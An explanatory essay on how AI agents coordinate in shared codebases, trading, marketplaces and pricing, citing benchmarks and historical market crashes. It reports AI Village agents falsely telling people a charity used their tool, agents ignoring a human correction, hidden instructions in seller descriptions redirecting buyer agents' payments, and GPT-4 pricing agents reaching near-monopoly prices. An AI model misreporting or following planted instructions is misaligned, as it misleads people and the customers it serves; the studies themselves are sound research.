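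Nobody knows how common semantic conflicts are. Xia and colleagues had agents redo 417 pairs of real pull requests from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and in 834 runs only one merged pair failed a test that both changes had passed separately. They then used a script to change 12 of Django's helper functions, for example by renaming them or adding a required input, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old versions. Of 108 runs, 105 failed after merging. Neither result gives the everyday rate, because the real pull requests had been through review, which had probably made them compatible, and the researchers designed the scripted changes to cause failures.

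### Two agents on one program

Controlled experiments can show how well agents cope when their tasks interact. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) has 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and receive one feature each. They work in separate copies and can message each other at any time. The evaluation merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as indentation, and runs the tests for both features. The researchers checked that every pair of features is compatible by writing a joint solution.

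Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If every agent's part had to work and the parts failed independently, the two-agent result would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual decline was steeper, so adding agents seems to have made each one's part less likely to work.

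Messages between agents significantly reduced merge conflicts for most of the models. The conflict rate was 29.4% when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 51.5% when it did not. Agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but messaging did not significantly raise the share of tasks they solved. Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. In one failed run, two agents divided up the line numbers correctly but never discussed which values their code should use. The researchers read 50 failures closely and attributed 42% to an agent that ignored work its partner had announced, and 32% to an agent that did not do what it had said it would.

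The agents in CooperBench start out as teammates, but in a large codebase, two programmers may each assign a task to an agent without knowing about the other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 paired tasks for that situation. In its complementary pairs, the two pieces of code must fit together. For example, one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes code that uses what it returns. In its contradictory pairs, both agents need to rewrite the same code. One might have to make a sort ignore capitalization while the other has to let it run in descending order. A single implementation can do both, but simply merging two separate ones fails.

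The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Token counts (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes) are relative to one agent doing both tasks.

| Arrangement | Contradictory pairs solved | Complementary pairs solved | Cost (contradictory / complementary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 / 1.12 |
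| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 / 1.14 |
| In parallel, told that a peer exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 / 1.21 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 / 1.43 |
| In parallel, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 / 1.43 |
| In parallel, with messages and the other's task | 56% | 83% | 2.74 / 1.31 |

With so few pairs, differences of a few points mean little, but the drop from 62% to 16% is clear. Six other combinations of model and software showed the same pattern. Better individual work did not eliminate the drop. When the agents could debug against the real tests for their own tasks, a single agent with both tasks solved 98% of the contradictory pairs, while two parallel agents solved 38%.

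Mediratta and colleagues found that 88% of the agents' conversations on contradictory pairs concerned the disputed code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But agents tended to check for messages only at the start and end of a turn. They left about a third of the messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Some pairs of agents agreed on a correct design but still failed, because one agent changed the quotation marks or import order, or because each left the merging to the other.

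Showing each agent the other's full task helped far more than the channel alone. Most pairs then named one agent as the owner of the disputed code. These pairs succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 29% for the rest, though naming an owner may have been easier on easier tasks, so ownership may not explain the whole difference. In 15% of conversations, one agent did both tasks and the other withdrew. That works for two agents, but a company with hundreds of agents can hardly give all the work to one.

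### Whether newer models close the gap

Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to fade as models got better at communicating. So far, communication has improved more than coordination. In January, Khatua and colleagues reported that agents' messages were vague and inaccurate. By November, agents were mostly discussing the right code. But on 47 CooperBench tasks reported in *Relic* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 alone and 13 as a pair, again a drop of half. Opus 4.8's drop was even larger on ParallACT's contradictory pairs, though those tasks are different and deliberately awkward. Mediratta and colleagues did not test the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, so the gap between solo and paired performance may have narrowed since.

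Absolute scores have risen. *Relic* reports 59.1% as the best published result for two peers on the full benchmark, after leaving out some broken tasks, and 79.1% for its own way of organising the agents. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from how people set the agents up.

Products such as Codex and Claude Code let a main agent split its job among subagents, which work at the same time and report back. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build entire programs from specifications, alone or with up to 20 subagents at once. On randomly drawn tasks, agents with subagents passed about one to five percentage points more of the hidden tests, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Two runs of the same setup on one task differed by about seven points on average, so a user could easily see no benefit.

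Subagents did not reliably save time either. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they cut the average run from 26.6 minutes to 19.3 on a benchmark that tests each module separately. On a second benchmark, which tests the whole program, runs took 40 minutes with subagents and 39 without. No test on that benchmark can pass until the file connecting the modules exists, and the main agent wrote that file later when it was also managing subagents.

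On hard tasks the gain was larger, but it shrank as models improved, from 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol to 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Lyu and colleagues attribute much of it to checking. The older model stopped working as soon as its own tests passed, and a single sentence telling it to probe an existing copy of the program first gained 6.7 points without any subagents. GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer before stopping. (Opus 5.5, in a small trial with one run per task, still gained 13 to 19 points from subagents on three programs.)

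One way to avoid coordination failures is to use fewer agents, which becomes more attractive as models improve. A team with one large job can often do this, but it doesn't help a project whose hundred contributors each have their own agent and request.

### Claims, records and queues

Software teams have long had ways to keep people from interfering with each other's work, and most of these carry over to agents in some form. They all reduce interference by making someone wait, look something up or hand over a decision.

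The simplest way to keep agents from doing the same task is to have each one claim a task before starting it, by recording in a shared place that the task is taken. Other agents then have to wait or pick something else. The claim is usually a lease, which expires unless the agent renews it, so a crashed agent can't block a task forever. When the agent finishes, it releases the lease.

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested whether letting agents claim tasks prevents duplicate work. He used grite, his open-source system, which stores these claims (leases) and task records in the Git repository and needs no central server. When 32 simulated agents worked without coordination, 78% of completed work repeated something another agent had already done. Leases alone reduced this only to 64%, because they stop agents from doing the same task at the same time but not from repeating it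 later. When agents also checked a shared record of finished tasks, the duplication disappeared, and the number of distinct tasks completed per round rose from 2.33 to 8.00.

In this simulation, coordination more than tripled useful output, though some claims were refused. Real agents may gain much less. Sarkar's agents were simple scripts that always obeyed the leases, and their tasks were independent and involved no actual code. Grite cannot force an agent to respect a lease. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes enforceable claims on the parts of the code that each agent may change, but it is a design paper, and its main test, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, had not yet been run.

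It also matters whether agents claim files or tasks. File locks would not have prevented the stale price if the cache and the bulk update had been in separate files. They also miss duplicated work. In the MergeGym data, 79.6% of the 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles shared no file. Claims on tasks would catch many of these pairs if both agents described the task in similar words.

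Making agents wait for one another can slow work considerably. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the history of 97 repositories under different rules for when an agent may start. Making every change wait for the one before it removed all overlaps in edited files, but the median repository took 167.3% longer to get through its work. A rule that held back only changes likely to overlap removed 91.7% of the overlaps and added 65.0% to the time. Even perfect foresight of overlaps would have added 33.4%. These figures count shared files, which are a poor guide to real conflicts, so some of the waiting would have been unnecessary.

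Agents produce better code when they work in turn. In ParallACT, letting the second agent start from the first one's finished work raised success on contradictory pairs from 16% to 54%, with about the same number of tokens. Working in turn is slower, though: ten one-hour tasks take ten hours in sequence and one hour in parallel. The second agent also overwrote the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory pairs. Showing it the history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because it mistook edits that didn't match its own instructions for errors.

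A merge queue lets agents write code in parallel but merges their changes in sequence. It combines each approved change with the main code and everything ahead of it in the queue, then runs the build and the tests on the result. The change merges if they pass and goes back to its author otherwise. Checking k changes this way takes k test runs instead of one for each of the k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, and it catches build conflicts as well as textual ones. If the tests take 20 minutes and run on one change at a time, at most 72 changes can merge in a day. Testing ten changes together is faster unless one fails, and if one change in ten is bad, only about 35% of such batches pass at the first attempt. A merge queue also catches only the semantic conflicts that some test covers, so it would have missed the cached-price conflict, which had no test.

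Shared records can prevent such conflicts earlier by showing agents what others have changed. In Xia and colleagues' scripted experiment, a short, accurate description of the other change rescued 82% of runs. But the researchers generated that description from a finished change, while agents working at the same time can report only plans and unfinished code.

Notes also go out of date, as they do in the AI Village, a long-running project by the research initiative AI Digest. There, 27 agents built on different models pursue goals together for eight hours a day, using a group chat and shared documents. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that after 40 actions an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a summary and continues from that. The summaries keep an entry such as "that issue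 has been resolved" but drop the doubts about it, so later agents take the matter as settled. GPT-5.4, one of the models in the Village, wrote that a stale note distorts shared understanding for everyone who reads it later.

The charity Heifer International politely turned down a benefits checker that the agents built. The agents recorded the reply as a sign of interest, and by the end of the campaign they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Corrections from people did not always help. When a technical fault got one agent voted out of a game, another agent recorded the fault as a false excuse even after an administrator confirmed that it was real. According to Kozobarich, the agents also write onboarding guides and lists of lessons that they rarely open again. The evidence from the Village is observational rather than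 experimental, and much of the work there is not programming, but coding agents that keep shared notes face the same problem.

Grite's log would solve only part of this problem. It makes every agent's copy of the record match and can carry signatures that show who wrote each entry, but a false or outdated entry will be wrong in every copy. Notes are easier to check in code than in charity campaigns, because a note can refer to a particular version or test, and the next agent can run the test instead of trusting the note.

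The remaining approach is to put one agent in charge of combining the work. The lead divides the job, gives each worker its own files, collects the results and resolves the conflicts. A May 2026 report by the CooperBench team shows why this helps. Peers that shared a Git repository kept copying each other's changes, and in 32% of cases they ended with identical code that contained only one of the two features. With a lead, 79% of the tasks produced conflicts, but the lead resolved most of them. According to *Relic*, the best published team with a lead solved 74.4% of the tasks, compared with 59.1% for peers.

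A lead also gives a human supervisor one agent to question and one combined change to read, though that change is as long as all its parts. But everything now waits for the lead, and its mistakes affect every agent's work. CooperBench traced 87% of the remaining failures to broken or incomplete integration. In one of Lyu and colleagues' long runs, which involved building a compiler, the main agent added an error check that rejected any text followed by a line break, including every import statement. It then ran 27 tests, but none caught the fault because they all used one-line programs.

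Dividing the files among agents can also leave necessary code unassigned. When agents rebuilt the programming language Lua, the main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. An agent working alone passed 76 tests that the team failed. Of those tests, 69 depended on code connecting the core to two of the libraries, and no agent on the team had the job of writing that code.

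## Trading faster than people can intervene

Programmers can usually let a change wait 20 minutes in a merge queue without much harm, but traders lose money when they wait because prices move. Financial firms therefore automated much of their trading long before AI agents existed, and more than once their software has done great damage before anyone could stop it. That software followed fixed rules, which makes its failures easier to analyze.

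### How a feedback loop forms

An electronic exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Someone who wants to sell immediately takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on. A large sale therefore pushes the price down. The size of the drop depends on the market's depth, the amount that others are offering to buy near the current price. Much of the depth comes from intermediaries, firms that buy from one trader and soon sell to another for a small profit. They try not to hold much at any time.

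A falling price can cause more selling. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Intermediaries' programs may reduce the amount they offer to buy when prices move quickly, so the next sale of the same size pushes the price down further. Some selling programs sell faster when trading volume rises, on the theory that a busy market can absorb more.

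A simple model shows how selling by volume can feed on itself. Each minute, a program sells a fraction *a* of the previous minute's trading volume. Each contract it sells changes hands *h* times before it reaches a buyer who keeps it, and other traders' business adds a steady *B* contracts a minute. The volume in minute *t* is then

V(t) = B + a × h × V(t − 1)

With *a* at 9% and *h* at 2, volume settles at about 1.2 times *B*. With *h* at 10, it settles at ten times *B*, and the program sells about eight times as fast as it does with *h* at 2, even though no new buyers want to own the contracts. If *h* is above about 11, volume and sales keep growing until the program has sold everything or something stops it.

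### The crash of 6 May 2010

A mutual fund company used a program with this rule, set at 9%, on the afternoon of the "flash crash". The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the American securities and futures regulators, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 the fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program set to ignore price and time, and the contracts sold in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of both price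 and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and hold few contracts at a time, bought some of the first contracts and accumulated about 3,300. Between 2:41 and the end of 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these and traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.

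With too few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began trading contracts with each other. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7%. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the exchange's software triggered the pause when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise have carried the price outside a range of six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. An auction then set a new starting price, as at the beginning of the day. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was almost back to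 its level before the drop.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing in the missing orders and causing the rally. It has an interest in saying so, and one event can't show what would have happened without the pause. But the fund's selling program provides some support. It sold roughly 35,000 contracts before the pause and 40,000 between the pause and about 2:51, while the price was rising, so the market could evidently absorb the sale once buyers returned. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

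Many individual shares fared worse. Trading firms had built pauses into their programs so that staff could check the data and the firm's losses before going on. As prices fell, many firms' programs paused at once. Some firms withdrew altogether. Others switched to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could follow only some of the shares.

When an exchange pauses trading, it stops buyers and sellers together, but a firm that pauses withdraws only its own offers and leaves everyone else's orders in the market. Orders to sell at any price traded against stub quotes, which are placeholder offers at absurd prices that market makers post only because they must always quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

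The crash did not require the fastest traders to behave unusually. Kirilenko and colleagues compared that afternoon with the previous three days and found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes did not change when prices collapsed. All the intermediaries in their data together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund was selling. An inspector watching the high-frequency programs on 5 May, the day before the crash, would have seen much the same behaviour.

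### Knight Capital and the price of a minute

On 1 August 2012, software malfunctioned at a single firm, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the malfunction to Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched it on. The old function had relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function.

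When the market opened, the eighth server started filling customers' orders and kept trading after those orders were filled. The router turned 212 orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

For an automated failure that someone has to halt, a first approximation is

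loss ≈ rate of loss × time to stop

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a cut-off after one minute would have limited the loss to about $10 million. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because unwinding a smaller position moves prices less. If the loss grew with the square of the position, for instance, the first minute would have cost about $230,000.

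Knight took 45 minutes to stop even though senior staff noticed at the opening that positions were piling up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limit and lagged when volume was high. Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there too and made the losses grow faster.

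Knight could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault. The account involved had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any system that could block orders. Unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have blocked orders almost at once.

Knight's staff also had chances to prevent the failure before trading began. From 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the disabled function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC found that a second technician checking the installation could have caught the server that had been missed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes it as the first enforcement action under the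 market access rule.

### Controls that do not wait for a person

In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have pre-trade limits. These are machine-speed controls, which software applies without waiting for a person. They must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look erroneous or duplicated.

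A pre-trade limit works only if every order passes through it. Knight had checks at earlier stages but no adequate one in the router, where 212 orders turned into millions. Its compliance department had nevertheless concluded that the firm met the rule. Limits also do little to stop large orders that are intentional. In 2010, the fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts and could afford to, so an ordinary credit limit might well have let the order through.

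A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. Knight had an automatic version that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar for the router. The kill switch is the easiest of these controls to justify because it directly shortens the time needed to stop trading. It still has to be triggered for the right system, whether by a person or by a threshold, and the firm is left holding whatever it has already bought. If many firms use one at the same moment, the market loses its buyers, as the share market did on 6 May.

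Within weeks of the flash crash, American exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in individual shares that had moved 10% in five minutes. The SEC approved the pauses for S&P 500 shares in June 2010 and for a longer list that September. Market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large enough fall, already existed, but none had tripped in May.

All trading pauses rely on traders reconsidering and some of them returning as buyers. Pauses can also cause the selling they are meant to stop, because traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two days in the first week, the index quickly fell to the second threshold once trading resumed, and the authorities suspended the rule.

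The 2010 report also suggested price bands, which forbid trades outside a range around the recent price but let trading within it continue. A band prevents a share that was worth $40 a moment earlier from being sold for a penny. The United States later adopted bands combined with pauses. If a share is stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Bands treat the recent price as roughly right, so they delay a justified fall as well as a mistaken one.

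A pause in one security can also lead to pauses in others, even when each pause works as designed. On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall at the opening, trading paused 1,278 times in 471 American shares and funds. When a share is paused, traders can no longer tell exactly what a fund that holds it is worth. They offer less for the fund, its price swings, and it pauses too.

Frequent batch auctions would change how the market works all day, instead of interrupting it in an emergency. The E-mini market fills orders at the same price first come, first served, so being marginally faster is worth money. If news makes a share on offer at $100 worth $101, the seller's program tries to withdraw the offer while others race to accept it. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges instead collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and execute them together at a single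 price. The seller has until the end of the interval to withdraw. If the offer is still there, the buyers bid against one another, so most of the $1 gain goes to the seller instead of the fastest program.

There is some evidence that such races matter. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the three days before the crash, prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought, as one would expect if these traders were picking off outdated offers. Exchanges already use auctions to start the trading day, and the E-mini's pause on 6 May ended with one. But Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders in batches every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. Batch auctions remove the reward for being a millisecond faster, but they would not have stopped Knight's router, and a tenth of a second between auctions gives a person no time to intervene.

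### What AI agents could change

In 2010 people decided to sell and a program carried out the sale. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes AI agents that could take over more of the process, from gathering information and forming a view to choosing and placing a trade. Gong argues that the danger to the market depends less on how clever the models are than on how varied they are, how directly their decisions lead to trades and how much supervisors can see. He expects firms to keep agents under human supervision and within tight limits in the near future.

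The most discussed risk is that many agents share an underlying model and react alike. Gong cites warnings about this from the OECD, the Financial Stability Board and, in 2025, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements. Elementary statistics shows why even slight similarity matters. If *N* traders each buy or sell a random amount with standard deviation *s*, and any two of them have correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of their combined order is

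s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

For 1,000 independent traders this is about 32*s*, because most of the buying and selling cancels out. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is about 318*s*, ten times as large.

Nobody has established how correlated AI trading agents would be in a real market. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) provides a small piece of experimental evidence from a simulated market in which language models post offers to buy and sell. The first offer varied widely between runs, but later agents' offers clustered around it. Clustering is expected among agents on the same side, since they have to beat the standing offer, but the opening offers of agents on the other side clustered too, without that constraint. A common cue can therefore draw agents' offers together even when their interests are opposed, though this simulated market is very different from a real stock exchange.

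The larger claims remain conjecture. Gong's model of the market is conceptual, and he uses data only to test how share prices respond to announcements about AI agents. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that autonomous trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, but the committee did not report that any model had learned this.

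If agents make whole trading decisions, trading pauses may also become less useful. The E-mini recovered because enough traders judged that the price was too low. Agents that run on the same model and read the same news during the pause may all reach the same conclusion and resume selling. But the program that sold 75,000 contracts without regard to price was very simple, and an agent that could consider how its own sales were affecting the market might have slowed down. Which effect is larger depends on how varied the agents are, and a bank can't easily find out what agents its competitors use.

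Small users are even harder to supervise with controls designed for brokers. If 820,000 households followed a popular trading agent's advice to sell $5,000 of shares each on the same afternoon, they would sell $4.1 billion in total, as much as the fund company did in 2010. No household would come near a credit limit, and if the households used many different brokers, only the agent's provider or someone watching the entire market could see the whole sale.

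### Agents that shop and sell

Markets for ordinary goods have no five-second pause and seldom need one, but speed matters there too. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft researchers, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market to see how agents would deal with one another on behalf of customers and businesses. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers deal with agents for 300 businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches, messages some businesses, receives proposals and pays for one.

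The researchers score each purchase in dollars, as its value to the customer minus the price paid. A purchase is worth twice the average price of the items if it includes everything the customer asked for, and nothing otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a meal with outdoor seating, and such a meal costs $20 on average. Paying $18 at a restaurant that meets every request gives a benefit of $22, while paying $18 at one without outdoor seating gives a loss of $18.

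GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit when the agents received the three best matches for each request. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models still did better than simply picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

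The best-known finding is that customers' agents favored whichever proposal arrived first, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever choosing the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though it was about 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor. They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

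I think this warning goes somewhat beyond the test. The three businesses were identical in the companion experiment on the order of search results, and the paper doesn't describe a different setup for the proposals. If the offers were equally good, accepting the first one left the customer no worse off and saved time. The stronger sign of harm is the loss from longer search results. The researchers offer the plausible hypothesis that this loss comes partly from agents accepting poor early offers.

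Later studies suggest that the order of offers still matters, though they don't exactly repeat the earlier test. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) had GPT and Gemini models haggle over a camera. They generally settled on a higher price when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and on a lower one when the buyer made the first offer. *PriceBench* (2026), a benchmark of how booking agents choose, treats a model's preferences as impossible to determine until the model can overcome the first-proposal effect.

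In one-to-one bargaining, agents can have the opposite problem of taking too long. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had language models bargain over supply contracts and compared them with theoretically rational negotiators. The models reached agreement in 98% to 99% of cases and captured about 95% of the possible value. But they needed three rounds on average, compared with one or one and a half for the rational pair. After the study accounted for delay, only about 66% of the value was left. A business that trained its agent to stop accepting first offers could easily end up with this problem instead.

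Sellers can also adapt to buyers that read every word. Bansal and colleagues tested this by writing false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions into businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the business whose description contained them.

*Toolflation* (2026) ran 20 markets for software tools in September 2026. The seller agents, which used newer models from five companies, wrote their own descriptions. They rewrote them often, from 77% of turns for Gemini 3.8 Flash to every turn for Grok 4.6. The market's rules rejected text that was too long, and Claude Opus 5 had text rejected for length 1,635 times in 760 turns. By the last round, every model's descriptions averaged between 280 and 297 units in length. The five companies' models ended up behaving in nearly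 the same way, though some of the similarity was due to the length rule.

Agents have also traded real goods. In December 2025, Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, a week-long market in which Claude agents negotiated for employees at its San Francisco office. The agents made 186 deals, for items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. NDTV reports that 69 people took part with $100 each, and that Claude asked them beforehand what they wanted to buy and sell and how their agent should bargain. The employees brought in and exchanged the goods themselves.

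The stakes were low and the traders were coworkers, so there was little reason to cheat. For more important purchases, Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents should assist people rather than replace them. Someone buying one snowboard can easily review the deal before paying. But if a company's agents made thousands of small purchases a day, its staff would have to approve them from a queue, and would soon face the same choice as the overloaded code reviewers.

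## Pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement

Knight Capital had a strong reason to stop its router because it was losing money. But when pricing software keeps prices too high, customers lose and sellers gain, so the people who could turn it off don't want to. Tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high just by reacting to one another, can occur without any fault in the software and is usually legal.

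### When undercutting does not pay

Suppose two petrol stations on the same road both charge a high price. Either could take many of the other's customers by charging a little less, but the other would see the new price and cut its own. Each station therefore has to weigh a brief gain in customers against the profit it would lose over time from lower prices.

Three symbols stand for one firm's profit in one period. πC is its profit when every firm charges the collusive price. πD is its profit when it deviates by undercutting rivals who still charge that price. πN is its profit when all firms compete. N stands for Nash equilibrium, here a set of prices at which no firm could earn more that period by changing only its own price. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of next period's profit is worth to the firm today. At δ = 0.95, a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today, and a dollar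 the period after is worth about 90 cents.

In the simplest form of punishment, once anyone undercuts, all firms charge the competitive price for ever. A firm that keeps the high price earns πC every period, which is worth πC/(1 − δ) today. A firm that undercuts earns πD once and πN from then on. Keeping the price high is at least as profitable if

πC/(1 − δ) ≥ πD + δπN/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

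δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN)

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus πC − πN, the profit a cheating seller loses in each later period. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove the same condition for two sellers who choose between a high and a competitive price. Both sellers have to meet it, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement.

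### What faster pricing changes

Now let *n* firms with equal costs sell exactly the same good, so that every customer buys from the cheapest. Together they can earn a monopoly profit π, or π/*n* each. A firm that undercuts by a cent takes almost all of π, while competition drives everyone's profit to zero. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (π − π/n)/π = 1 − 1/n

so collusion can hold among at most 1/(1 − δ) firms.

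A period is the time an undercutter has before its rivals respond. Suppose firms value profit a year from now 10% less than profit today. If prices change once a year, δ is 0.9 and at most 10 firms can sustain the high price. If prices change daily, δ is about 0.999711 and the limit rises to about 3,460 firms, because cheating earns one day's extra sales instead of a year's, while the punishment lasts just as long.

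Few markets have 3,650 sellers of the same good, so when firms reprice daily, patience no longer limits collusion. The firms may still not collude, because always charging the competitive price is also an equilibrium, however patient they are. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory describes which outcomes can last but does not predict which one a particular learning process will reach. To collude, the firms still have to arrive at a high price without discussing it, notice when one of them cuts its price, and expect price cuts to be punished.

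Changing prices more often can also make up for a rival's failure to notice every price cut. In a second result, Keppo and colleagues assume that a rival detects a price cut with probability ρ. For two firms selling the same good, the threshold for δ is then 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 with perfect detection and 0.91 with a one-in-ten chance of detection. Firms that change prices yearly, at δ = 0.9, would just miss the higher threshold, but firms that change them daily would pass it easily.

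### From trial and error to language models

Software can learn to collude without being told to. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* with Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error and keeps its estimates in a table. Two programs sold similar products. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. Its table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 cells, one for each combination of its next price and the two previous prices. The programs chose prices at random at first, then did so less often over time. After each period, a program adjusted one cell based on the profit it had just made and the future profit it then expected. The programs knew nothing about demand and could not communicate.

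Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs' profit gain, measured on a scale from 0% for the competitive profit to 100% for the monopoly profit, ended between 70% and 90%. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Less patient programs colluded less, roughly as the theory predicts. Lowering the discount factor δ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from over 80% to 16%. Programs without memory, which cannot punish, priced almost competitively. Collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial.

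In a typical setting, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day or 19 months at one price a minute. The firm would lose profit on the random prices its program tried while learning. Prices began to rise much earlier, but learning was slow enough that sceptics had good reason to doubt that any real firm would use such a program.

Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained when firms start using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw its cost, both firms' prices and its own results for up to 100 past periods, and the notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor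 was also a machine.

Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. The first added that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write either version without intending collusion.

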